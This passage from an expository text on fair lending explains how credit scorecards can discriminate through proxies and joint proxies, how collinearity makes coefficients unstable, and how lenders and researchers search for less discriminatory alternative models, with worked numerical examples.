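The method can also fail if the outcome reflects bias. Suppose loan officers once refused everyone from a district because most of its residents were Black. They refused the white residents too, so a model trained to copy their decisions would give the district a large negative coefficient, and adding race to the regression would not remove it. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) tested several remedies on mortgage decisions altered to contain bias. When the bias acted through a proxy, averaging over both the protected attribute and the problematic input could work better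 than averaging over the attribute alone. This is less of a problem for scorecards, which usually learn from repayment rather than officers' decisions, but it remains because earlier decisions determined whose repayment the lender could observe.

### Inputs that reveal a group only together

So far there has been one input to worry about. With two, a lender can check each one and still miss a perfect proxy.

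Let *Z* be 1 for applicants in group B and −1 for applicants in group A, with equal numbers in each group. Let *X*₂ be an input that is independent of *Z* and is 1 or −1 equally often, so the four combinations of *Z* and *X*₂ are equally common among applicants. Let a second input, *X*₁, equal *Z* − *X*₂.

| Group | *Z* | *X*₂ | *X*₁ | *X*₁ + *X*₂ | Score: 10*X*₁ + 20*X*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
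| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −20 |

The squared correlation between *X*₂ and *Z* is 0, because *X*₂ is 1 for half of each group. For *X*₁ it is 0.5, because half of its variance comes from *Z* and half from *X*₂. Yet the two inputs sum to exactly *Z*. A reviewer who checked each input separately for correlation with the group would question *X*₁ and pass *X*₂, even though adding *X*₂ to *X*₁ turns a partial indicator of the group into a perfect one.

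Real inputs will not fit together so neatly, but the same thing can happen in a weaker form. Age is a weak predictor of whether someone is an immigrant, and so is the length of their credit history. Subtracting the length of the credit history from age gives the age at which the person first had credit, which will tend to be high for people who arrived in the country as adults. A scorecard that gives points for both inputs can pick up that difference without having a row for it.

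### Searching the formula

In the last column of the table, each applicant's score is 10*X*₁ + 20*X*₂. This equals 10*Z* + 10*X*₂, so half of the variation in scores comes purely from group membership. Finding this requires looking at parts of the formula, not just the inputs or the final score.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses this as the basis for defining a proxy as an intermediate calculation in the model that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and can change the decision. In the paper's examples, a bank operates where ZIP code indicates race. If it lends only in mostly white ZIP codes, it is using a proxy. It is not using one if it chooses some ZIP codes that are mostly white and some that are mostly Black, because it could have inferred race from the address but did not. In a third example, the bank lends in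 the mostly white ZIP codes and also approves people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably turn it down. The bank is still sorting people by race, even though approval rates are equal and the adverse impact ratio is 1.

Nobody could be sure of catching the last bank by watching only what goes into its model and what comes out. Datta and colleagues proved a general version of this point. They started from four conditions that a definition of proxy use ought to meet:

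- A model that takes the attribute as an input and lets it affect the result is using it.
- Replacing the attribute with a calculation that predicts it perfectly does not change the verdict.
- Adding an input that has no effect does not change the verdict either.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute cannot be using it.

No definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy all four, because the calculation that stands in for the attribute may cancel out of the overall relationship between them. Their own definition therefore depends on how the formula is written. An auditor needs the formula to apply this definition, which favours readable models, though their software could also break down random forests, which combine many decision trees.

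Datta and colleagues tried the software on 125 Japanese credit applications from 1992. The data came with an expert's rules, including one that refused credit to unemployed, unmarried women, which a comment in the file described as quite discriminatory. The researchers removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tree's decisions had an association with gender of 0.005, while its first question, whether the applicant was jobless, had one of 0.020. Part of a model can therefore be more closely tied to a group than its decisions are, although with 125 people such small differences could easily be chance. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to judge whether a proxy is acceptable, and suggest that a lender might well justify asking about joblessness.

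Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to formulas that add up weighted inputs, as a scorecard does. They call any part of such a formula a component. With *c* for an input's coefficient and *x* for its value, a component is

$$P = \sum_j \alpha_j c_j x_j, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_j \le 1$$

so it may include all of an input's contribution, none of it or any fraction. Fractions matter in the example, where taking all of 10*X*₁ and half of 20*X*₂ gives 10*Z*. Two numbers then describe the component:

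$$\text{association} = \frac{\text{Cov}(P,Z)^2}{\text{Var}(P)\,\text{Var}(Z)}, \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(\text{score})}$$

Association is the squared correlation between a component and the protected attribute. Influence is the component's variance as a fraction of the score's, and can exceed 1 when other parts of the formula cancel the component out. A model has proxy use if some component passes a chosen threshold on both measures. The component 10*Z* has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5, so it would count as a proxy under almost any thresholds.

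Because there are infinitely many components, Yeom and colleagues search them geometrically. They represent each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, and the correlation between two variables sets the angle between their arrows. Components with a strong enough association with *Z* lie inside a cone around the arrow for *Z*, or around its opposite if the correlation is negative. They then look for the longest arrow in either cone that can be made from the model's inputs.

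Finding a proxy exactly can be hard, so Yeom and colleagues also solve an easier problem, in which they add up the lengths of the separate pieces instead of measuring the length of their sum. This makes it a second-order cone program, which standard software can solve quickly, in under a second in their tests. The sum of the lengths is never smaller than the true length, so if it is below the influence threshold, the model contains no proxy by the chosen standard. If it is above the threshold, the model may or may not contain a proxy.

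They tested the search on Communities and Crime, a public file of census and police data on 1,994 American towns and other communities. Each row describes a place rather than a person, and the file does not contain credit data. After removing inputs that directly measured race or had missing values, they fitted a linear regression to the remaining 90 to predict violent crime. The protected attribute was the Black percentage of the population minus the white percentage. One component, made from 58 of the 90 inputs, had an association of 0.85 with this attribute and an influence of 0.34. The highest association for any single input was 0.73, so a reviewer who tested the inputs one by one would have underestimated how closely part of the model tracked race.

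Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions. The other inputs cancelled most of this variation. Declaring any single input justified made little difference, because related inputs formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

Yeom and colleagues also report that the model amplified racial bias, since its predictions had an association of 0.65 with the racial measure, compared with 0.48 for actual crime rates. Some of that increase is to be expected from any regression, because predictions leave out the variation in the outcome that the inputs cannot explain. Without that variation, they correlate more closely with anything the inputs do capture.

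A second test found weaker proxies in an eight-input model that Chicago's police used to estimate who might be involved in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues did not have the model, so they fitted a linear approximation to the scores of 290,085 people. The approximation explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. No component whose association with race was 0.04 or more had an influence above 0.05. Much of the proxy use they found came from one input, gang membership. When they treated that input as justified, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033.

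Most scorecards have more than eight inputs and fewer than 90. Town averages also tend to correlate more strongly than facts about individuals. The 0.85 figure is therefore evidence that a combination of inputs can be a stronger proxy than the best single input, but it is a poor guide to how strong a proxy would be in a real scorecard.

### Values that give a group away

Correlation can also miss a proxy within a single input. An input might be uninformative about the protected attribute for most applicants but reveal it almost with certainty for a few. Sharma (2026) proposed a test for this in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

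The test divides an input into values or ranges and finds the one in which the group makes up the largest share. If that share reaches a threshold, the input is a proxy. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. Where a group makes up half of all applicants, a value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it before 95% of the people with that value belong to the group. For a group that makes up 3% of applicants, it would have to be 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, called the Bayes factor, and works out the threshold from it:

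$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

Here *B* is the Bayes factor and *π* is the group's share of all applicants. If the Bayes factor is 19 and the group makes up 20% of applicants, the threshold is 83%.

In one simulation with 10,000 records, the group made up 86% of the records in a narrow range of the input, but the correlation between group membership and the input was 0.02 over the full range. The test would flag that input, which a reviewer relying on correlation would miss. On a public census file, the test flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam as revealing that someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a common measure of overall association, ranked birth in the United States above all three.

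Sharma also offers a way to repair a proxy without dropping it. In California income data, about 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12% of people overall. At a Bayes factor of 3, education was a proxy for that category. Sharma added a correction to each person's education value, computed from the person's other inputs. When a neural network computed the correction, the model kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that education had contributed, at the three settings that reduced the proxy most. Sharma does not consider that, in a scorecard, a person could no longer work out by hand a row whose value depends on a neural network.

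The test is applied to one input at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can pass it separately and still reveal a group together. Suppose a scorecard has ten yes-or-no inputs, and a yes to each is twice as common in the group as outside it. Suppose also that the answers are independent of one another, both within the group and outside it. If the group makes up 20% of applicants, it makes up 33% of those who answer yes to any one question, and each input would pass even with the threshold set at a Bayes factor of 3. But group members are 1,024 times as likely as other applicants to answer yes to all ten, so the group makes up 99.6% of those who do.

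If a lender has estimated applicants' race partly from their addresses, it cannot use those estimates to test whether ZIP code is a proxy for race, because the estimates already depend on where applicants live.

### What counts as a proxy

Fagan, Sharma, Yeom and others do not all mean the same thing by "proxy". Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed earlier definitions and found that some are based on statistical dependence, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

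The loosest definition of a proxy is any input associated with a protected attribute. This would include nearly everything on a loan application, since income, savings and payment history all differ between groups.

A stricter family of definitions depends on why the input predicts default. According to Sharma, the Federal Reserve's researchers count an input as a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because of its association with a group. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, a page on the company's website, uses "mostly" instead of "only", and Prince and Schwarcz use "at least in part".

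Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer that uses a model to set prices and charges members of a Facebook group more. The group campaigns for African Americans to have access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. If the insurer knew everyone's genes, membership would not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more may be Black, because it would predict claims just as well if the insurer took race into account.

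These differences in wording change the verdict on the recent move from the start of this section.

| Definition | Is a recent move a proxy for group B? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Has an association with the group | Yes | Group B makes up 50% of movers and 25% of others |
| Predicts only through the group (Federal Reserve) | No | Movers default more often within each group |
| Predicts mostly through the group (Upstart) | No | The group supplies a third of the coefficient |
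| Predicts partly through the group (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | The group supplies a third of the coefficient |
| Forms an influential component associated with the group (Yeom and colleagues) | Yes, at thresholds of 0.05 | Association is 0.067 and influence is 1 |
| Has a value that reveals the group (Sharma) | No, at a Bayes factor of 3 | Moving is 1.7 times as common in group B |

Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve's definition depends on what the model predicts. The same input might be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud, and applying the definition requires data on outcomes. This is inconvenient for a lender that wants to approve a list of inputs once and reuse it, but any explanation of why an input predicts default has to refer to default. Sharma's test measures how much an input reveals about group membership, so a lender using it could reject an input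 that is an excellent and fair predictor of repayment. Sharma recognises this problem with credit scores, which lenders and regulators accept even though they differ between groups. Sharma suggests considering the Bayes factors of accepted inputs when choosing the threshold, but the standard would then partly reflect whatever lenders already use.

Yeom and colleagues' basic definition similarly treats any association with the protected attribute as suspect, so a component made up of late payments could count as a proxy if one group paid late more often. They allow a lender to exempt one input that it can justify. The exemption does not cover a combination that is a much stronger proxy than the exempt input alone, so a lender with a good reason for using *X*₁ could not use that reason to justify *X*₁ + *X*₂.

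The causal definition in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives different answers again. It requires that changing the proxy have no overall effect on the prediction when direct and indirect effects are combined. Suppose living in a certain district lowers people's savings by one band, and each band is worth 10 points. Living there then lowers an applicant's score by 10 points, even if the scorecard has no row for the district. To remove the effect, the lender would have to add a row that gives residents 10 points. A person reading both scorecards would probably suspect the second one, because only it mentions the district.

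That scorecard might still fail Yeom and colleagues' test, because the savings row is a component and may be strongly associated with race regardless of the district row. The two approaches differ on whether one part of a formula can offset another. The causal approach also requires a diagram of what causes what, which a lender cannot draw from its records alone.

Prince and Schwarcz suggest that firms should offer regulators a plausible causal story for the inputs that matter most, and they report that New York's financial regulator introduced such a requirement for life insurers that use outside data. An input with a causal link to the outcome can still act as a proxy, contrary to their reasoning. If moving house really did cause the 10 percentage points of extra default within each group, the lender could offer a plausible causal story, but a third of the coefficient would still come from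 group membership, which the model omits.

Unintentional proxy discrimination does not require a search through many inputs. The regression in the example had only one, which any credit officer would have thought reasonable. Prince and Schwarcz think that people rarely discriminate by proxy without meaning to, and that checking for obvious proxies such as ZIP code usually prevents it. They see unintentional proxy discrimination as a problem of AI, which searches large numbers of inputs without any theory of why they matter. More inputs do offer more ways to reconstruct a missing attribute.

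The new Regulation B covers only intentional proxies, so most of these effects would fall outside it, because a regression produces them without anyone intending it. But Fagan, writing about university admissions, argues that discrimination becomes a more plausible explanation once a decision-maker knows that an input is a near-perfect substitute for race and keeps using it when other inputs would do. By that reasoning, a lender that tests for proxies and ignores the results could be worse off in court than one that never tested.

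### Limits on proxy power

Because almost every useful input has some association with some group, Fagan considers three ways the law could limit that association. It could ban proxies outright, which he thinks makes sense only for perfect or near-perfect substitutes for the protected attribute. It could require the model with the least "proxy power" among those that predict equally well. Or it could allow any model whose proxy power stays below a set cap.

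A cap would be cheaper to enforce than case-by-case comparison, and a lender could stop looking for alternatives once its model complied. Fagan uses 5% as an illustration and thinks experience might lower it to 3% or raise it to 6% or more. He would largely keep the existing rules, under which the plaintiff has to find the better model, so he wants plaintiffs to have data for testing one.

The analysis depends on how one measures proxy power. Fagan's main suggestion is to use R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. The analyst compares the model's R² before and after adding race. If R² rises from 65% to 70%, the model's proxy power is 5%. Fagan gives an example of a cap on proxy power under which a model that gains 4 percentage points passes and one that gains 6 fails.

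This measure is seriously flawed because the increase counts only what race adds to what the inputs already explain, so it is smallest when the inputs contain the most information about race. In Fagan's own example of the divorced borrowers, surname changes and joint accounts already explain everything, so adding marital status does not raise R². The two most complete proxies in his article would therefore have a proxy power of zero. The loan file at the start of this section shows the opposite error. Moving explains 3.9% of the variation in default, and moving and group membership together explain 10.0%, so the increase of 6.1 percentage points would exceed the cap. If everyone in group B had moved and nobody in group A had, making moving a perfect stand-in for the group, the increase would be zero and the lender would comply.

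Fagan warns that R² can mislead and mentions other measures. One multiplies each input's correlation with race by its importance in the model and adds up the results. This would catch a perfect single proxy but miss part of the problem when inputs combine to form a proxy, because *X*₂ would contribute nothing to the total.

A regulator could instead use Yeom and colleagues' two thresholds as a cap, banning any component that exceeds both the association threshold and the influence threshold. The search would cover combinations of inputs as well as single inputs. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 already means a correlation of about 0.22. At that level, many ordinary scorecards might fail because of inputs such as payment history, and the regulator would have to decide which of those inputs to exempt.

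## Why correlated inputs make coefficients unreliable guides

Many inputs on a credit scorecard are strongly correlated, which statisticians call collinearity. For example, people who got their first credit card long ago have usually had other loans for a long time too, so a regression has little evidence for how to divide the points between the two inputs. A small change in the data can move points from one to the other, or turn a bonus into a penalty.

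### What a coefficient measures

Suppose a lender predicts repayment from the years since an applicant's first credit card (card history) and the years since their first loan (loan history). This example keeps the arithmetic simple by using ordinary linear regression and standardizing every variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two histories have a correlation of 0.9. Among loans made in the spring, repayment has a correlation of 0.30 with card history and 0.35 with loan history.

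If card history were the only input, its coefficient would be 0.30. With loan history also in the model, it is −0.08. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which takes its name from three econometricians, explains the change. A coefficient in a regression with several inputs always equals the result of three steps:

1. Predict the input from all the other inputs.
2. Subtract that prediction, which leaves the part of the input that the others cannot account for.
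3. Regress the outcome on this remainder alone.

Here the best prediction of card history is 0.9 times loan history. The remainder has a variance of 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, and its covariance with repayment is 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.35, or −0.015. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the coefficient:

$$b_{\text{card}} = \frac{0.30 - 0.9 \times 0.35}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{-0.015}{0.19} = -0.08$$

The same steps give loan history a coefficient of 0.42. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), an analyst may also subtract the other inputs' predictions from the outcome, but only the subtraction from the input is essential. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result to Yule in 1907 and describes it as pure linear algebra, so it holds for any loan dataset, however the data arose. Software fits a logistic regression by repeating a weighted linear regression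 until the coefficients settle, so the last round includes a weighted version of the same subtraction.

The −0.08 therefore means that among people with equally long loan histories, those who had held cards for longer repaid slightly less often. It does not mean that a long card history is a bad sign. If the lender added age to the model, the coefficient would describe differences among people of the same age with equally long loan histories, and it might change sign again. The omitted-variable bias described in the previous section also results from changing the list of inputs.

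### How overlap adds noise

Subtracting what loan history predicts removes 81% of the variation in card history. The regression has to estimate the coefficient from the remaining 19%, which makes the estimate less precise. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the loss:

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R^2}$$

*R*² here is the share of one input's variation that the other inputs predict, not a measure of how well the model predicts repayment. The VIF is the factor by which this overlap multiplies the variance of the input's estimated coefficient. It multiplies the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance, by the square root of the VIF.

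| Correlation between two inputs | *R*² | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

When two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the lender needs about five times as many loans to estimate a coefficient as precisely as it could if the inputs were unrelated. This multiple is called the variance inflation factor (VIF), and analysts often treat a VIF of 5 or 10 as a warning.

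With more than two inputs, the VIF can be high even if no two inputs are strongly correlated. If an input were the sum of ten independent inputs with equal variances, its correlation with each would be only 0.32, but the ten together would predict it perfectly, so its VIF would be infinite. A reviewer who checked the inputs only in pairs would miss this, just as they would miss a joint proxy.

### Two files, two signs

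The lender refits the model to its autumn loans. Only the correlation between card history and repayment has changed, from 0.30 to 0.33. With 1,000 loans in each file, chance alone would often produce a difference of that size.

| | Spring loans | Autumn loans |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of card history with repayment | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Correlation of loan history with repayment | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Coefficient of card history | −0.08 | +0.08 |
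| Coefficient of loan history | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Variation in repayment explained | 12.4% | 12.4% |

The two models explain exactly the same share of repayment, but a long card history lowers the score in one and raises it in the other. If the lender scored the same applicants with both, the scores would have a correlation of 0.98. If it approved the top-scoring 30% under each model, about 5 in 100 applicants would get different decisions.

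Those 5 may not be a random selection. Suppose members of group B get their first card later than members of group A, by one standard deviation on average, but take out their first loan at the same age. The spring model puts group B's average score 0.08 above group A's, and the autumn model puts it 0.08 below. Scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, so each gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and the lender approves 30% of group A, it approves 38% of group B with the spring model and 23% with the autumn model. The adverse impact ratio is 1.27 with the spring model and 0.76 with the autumn model, and the second ratio is below the four-fifths threshold. A full standard deviation is a large difference for a group to show on only one of two such similar inputs. With half that difference, the ratios would be 1.13 and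 0.87.

More data would help establish the sign of the card coefficient. With 1,000 loans, its standard error is about 0.07, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero. With 100,000 loans, the standard error is 0.007, and a large lender could tell whether the coefficient was positive or negative in a model with these two inputs. However, the estimate would still depend on which other inputs the model includes.

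### When overlap does no harm

Statisticians often reply that collinearity harms interpretation but not necessarily prediction, and the example supports this. The spring model would explain 11.9% of the variation in repayment among autumn applicants, against 12.4% for a model fitted to the autumn loans. The spring coefficient for card history is 0.16 lower than the autumn one, and the coefficient for loan history is 0.14 higher. Most people with a long card history also have a long loan history, so the two errors nearly cancel.

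These errors cancel only while the inputs keep moving together. If the lender expanded into a country where people often get cards years before they borrow in other ways, the correlation might be much lower. If the inputs were uncorrelated and the autumn coefficients were the true ones, the same mistake would add more than nine times as much squared error to the predictions. The reply therefore holds when new applicants resemble the old ones in how their inputs relate to each other, not just in the average of each input.

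Even then, it concerns accuracy over all applicants. Group B does not follow the usual pattern, so its scores depend on how points are divided between the correlated inputs, which is the hardest part of the regression to estimate.

The reply also does not help a lender that takes its reason codes from the points. A short card history earns above-average points in the spring model, so it could never be given as a reason for refusal, but it could be the main reason in the autumn model.

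### What scorecard builders do about it

A negative coefficient on card history would look wrong to any credit officer. Builders can remove it by dropping one of the overlapping inputs or by imposing a sign constraint, which keeps the coefficient from going below zero. *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) describes a readable credit model that allows such constraints, for example to ensure that a higher income never lowers the chance of approval.

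Their model also allows penalties on large coefficients. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the error that the regression minimizes, and a lasso penalty adds a multiple of their absolute values. Ridge shrinks the coefficients of overlapping inputs towards each other, while the lasso often sets some to exactly zero. The table shows what each remedy does to the two files, using a multiple of 0.1 for both penalties. Each cell gives the coefficient for card history, then the one for loan history.

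| Method | Spring loans | Autumn loans |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −0.08 and 0.42 | 0.08 and 0.28 |
| Drop card history | none and 0.35 | none and 0.35 |
| Sign constraint | 0 and 0.35 | 0.08 and 0.28 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.04 and 0.29 | 0.12 and 0.22 |
| Lasso penalty | 0 and 0.30 | 0.05 and 0.25 |

All of these models explain between 12.0% and 12.4% of the variation in repayment in the data they were fitted to, so the lender could defend any of them on accuracy. Every remedy removes the unexpected sign, but leaves the reader of the finished table with less information.

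When the lender drops card history, the coefficient of loan history picks up its effect. In the autumn file, this omitted-variable bias raises the coefficient from 0.28 to 0.35. A reader would take all 0.35 as the effect of a long loan history. An applicant with old loans and a new card would score higher, as if she also had a long card history.

A sign constraint produces a plausible table of coefficients whether or not the data support the required signs. In the spring file, the constraint sets the input's coefficient to zero, which gives the same model as dropping the input. A reader who saw the zero would not know that the unconstrained estimate had been negative, which might have been a useful warning about the data.

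Ridge makes the two inputs look more equally important than the evidence requires, because it tends to split a shared effect between them. The lasso can do the opposite by dropping one of them. In the spring file it leaves out card history, but if the correlation of card history with repayment had been 0.40 instead of 0.30, it would have kept card history and left out loan history. A zero coefficient from the lasso can mean that an input does not matter, or only that a similar input predicted repayment slightly better.

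### The same data, several stories

These problems also arise in models that use curves instead of straight lines. In a generalized additive model (GAM), each input has its own curve, and an applicant's score is the sum of the values read from those curves. A GAM is as readable as a scorecard, with graphs in place of rows. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether different methods of fitting GAMs to the same data lead a reader to the same conclusions.

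One of their ten datasets is COMPAS, which has six inputs for each of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records who reoffended. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who reoffended above one who did not. They highlight three models with AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs of each method. Yet race had almost no effect in one of these models and a strong effect in another. In the third, time spent in jail had no effect on predicted risk, although in one of the others risk rose steeply with it.

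The methods' results for race differed partly because they divide effects among inputs differently. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of a method that builds up its curves in many small steps. One version takes the inputs in turn, using each to reduce the remaining error. The other picks the most useful input at every step, and by the time it might reach race, stronger inputs correlated with race already account for most of the effect. A reader looking for racial bias would see a flat line for race and might conclude there was none. Chang and colleagues warn that the bias may be in an input such as ZIP code, where nobody would recognize it.

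They prefer the version that spreads credit across all the inputs, because it makes such patterns visible. This is sensible for someone exploring data, although they acknowledge there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the true causes. They also report that the version favouring strong inputs predicts worse for small minorities. On a census file used to predict income, its error measure was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". The evidence from COMPAS is weaker. The error was 6% higher for Asian defendants, of whom the file contained only 31, and 2% lower for Native Americans, of whom it contained only 11.

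Accuracy cannot show which model's curves are right. To test this, Chang and colleagues kept real inputs but generated new outcomes from known curves. Each method tended to recover the truth best when the curves came from a model of its own type. Splines, which draw smooth curves, were the most misleading because they could rank well on accuracy and still draw the wrong curves. They did particularly badly when the true risk jumped suddenly. With real data, an analyst doesn't know the true shape in advance and so cannot pick the method that suits it.

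### From many coefficients to many models

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes two ways equally accurate models can differ. Procedural multiplicity means they work differently inside but may still reach the same decisions, while predictive multiplicity means they reach conflicting decisions about particular people. The spring and autumn models mostly show procedural multiplicity, as they disagree on 5 of every 100 decisions. When many decisions conflict, the effect on groups can be much larger.

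Suppose 50 people from each group apply, and 40 in each group would repay. Two scorecards each make 20 mistakes.

| | Scorecard P | Scorecard Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Group B approved | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Refused, though they would repay | 10, all in group B | 5 in each group |
| Approved, though they would default | 10, all in group A | 5 in each group |
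| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If all loans are the same size, the lender makes the same profit from scorecard P as from scorecard Q. Q is a less discriminatory alternative to P, which means it serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller group disparity. A reader could learn every row of P and find no hint that Q exists, because the points describe only P.

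Less discriminatory alternatives matter in disparate impact claims, which usually have three steps, according to Kumar and colleagues. The claimant shows that a policy falls more heavily on a protected group, the lender shows a legitimate business need for it, and the claimant can then show that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that such an alternative almost certainly exists in practice. If a model is less accurate than the best the data allow, other models can match its accuracy while making different mistakes, and the lender would need luck to have chosen the one with the smallest disparity.

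Such a model is easier to find once it is known who repaid, because anyone can then rearrange the mistakes in the old file to give the groups equal results. A lender needs a model that also works on people whose repayment is not yet known, so a search's results on new data count for more than its results on the data it searched.

### How lenders search

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Most described a drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input, refits the model, records the change in disparity and accuracy, then restores the input before removing the next. One engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works, and others blamed the complexity of newer models.

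Dropping one input at a time to find the source of a disparity can mislead even in a model with only two inputs, if they are collinear. Suppose group B is one standard deviation behind group A on both card history and loan history. With the autumn coefficients, group B's average score is 0.36 lower. If the lender drops card history, the gap is 0.35, and if it drops loan history instead, the gap is 0.33. The remaining input picks up most of what the dropped one contributed. An analyst might therefore report that neither input causes much of the disparity, although together they cause all of it.

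Another approach is to train many models and keep the fairest one that is accurate enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, using public data about income, employment and mortgages. They drew samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on random parts of each sample, using logistic regression and two more flexible methods. The gap between the groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average.

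Fitting a logistic regression twice to the same records produces the same model, so the variety among the logistic regressions came from differences in the records used to fit them. A lender with a million loans would find less variety, because any two large random subsets of its records are much alike. Hays and colleagues also expect this, and present their figures as an illustration of the method, not a forecast for real lenders.

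Sceptics object that a search for a fairer model could go on forever, since the next one might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. The lender decides how much a given reduction in disparity is worth to it and what training another model costs, then stops once the expected gain is worth less than that cost. The chance of improvement falls with each model. If models come at random and there are no ties, the 61st has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far. Their procedure calculates an upper limit on the expected gain as the search proceeds, which the lender could show to a court as evidence that it had looked hard enough. In most of their tests, the procedure trained tens of models more than necessary, and more still with logistic regression. The extra models added little cost, at roughly four thousandths of a cent each on their small samples.

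### Searching every linear model

For models that add up weighted inputs, a lender can do better than random retraining. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) treats the weights as unknowns in an optimization problem. In its experiments, software searches for the weights that minimize the difference between groups in the share of good payers refused. The new model must not refuse more good payers overall, or approve more defaulters, than the lender's existing model. Because the software can rule out whole ranges of weights at once, it can sometimes prove that no linear model with those inputs would achieve a smaller difference on the data within these limits.

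They ran the search on a FICO file of 10,459 applicants and 147 yes-or-no inputs. An ordinary logistic regression refused good payers with little credit history 13.9 percentage points more often than other good payers. The search found other weights that cut this gap to 3.3 points on the data used in the search. On applicants outside that data, the gap fell from 10.2 points to 2.3. Both models are linear, so the lender could print either as a table of points.

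One limitation is that having little credit history is not a protected attribute, though Gillis and colleagues chose it because it leads to disparities between protected groups. Another is that the alternative did slightly worse than the original on the new applicants, though it was no worse on the data used to find it. It refused 52.1% of good payers instead of 51.2%, and approved 12.6% of defaulters instead of 11.6%.

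In a file of 1,000 German loans, with sex as the protected attribute, the alternative model reduced the disparity from 6.9 points to 4.7 on the 200 loans held back for testing. But it approved 38 of the 61 defaulters, while the original approved 21. It also approved 30 more good payers, but Gillis and colleagues assume that a lender needs three good accounts to make up for one default. The lender would therefore need 51 more good payers to make up for the 17 extra defaults, and would lose money by switching. They ran 18 audits with different data, models and lending conditions, and the disparity fell on new data in 15 of them. That supports the claim that fairer linear models are common, but a lender would still have to check that the replacement works on new applicants.

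A search can also change how the lender groups each input's values into bands. Pangia and colleagues choose bands that make each input as informative as possible about default and, where the input might cause a disparity, as uninformative as possible about group membership. They measure both by information value, which multiplies the difference between two groups' shares in each band by the logarithm of the ratio of those shares, then adds up the results. The example scorecard at the start uses years at current address. Suppose half of group B is in the band for under two years, against a quarter of group A, and the rest of each group is split equally between the other bands. Merging the two shortest bands then cuts the information about group from 0.27 to 0.07, while the information about default falls only from 0.14 to 0.10. The table becomes even simpler to read, but the lender can no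 longer distinguish applicants with a default rate of 29% from those with a rate of 20%.

Outsiders also cannot see the lender's data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a claimant train as few as seven small models, plot the best combinations of error and disparity, and use a formula to estimate what a model as large as the lender's could achieve. If the lender's model has a greater disparity than the estimate for the same error, an alternative with less disparity probably exists. The paper tests this only on synthetic data. For a scorecard the extrapolation would add little, because the claimant's difficulty would be getting the loan data, and training a full-size scorecard on it would take little compute.

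### What the search may use

The methods that work best use data on group membership, but many lenders fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues found that lenders often keep this data from the people who build models. A separate team tests the finished model and may tell the builders to change it without showing them the results. One engineer described going back and forth trying to fix a model without access to the analysis.

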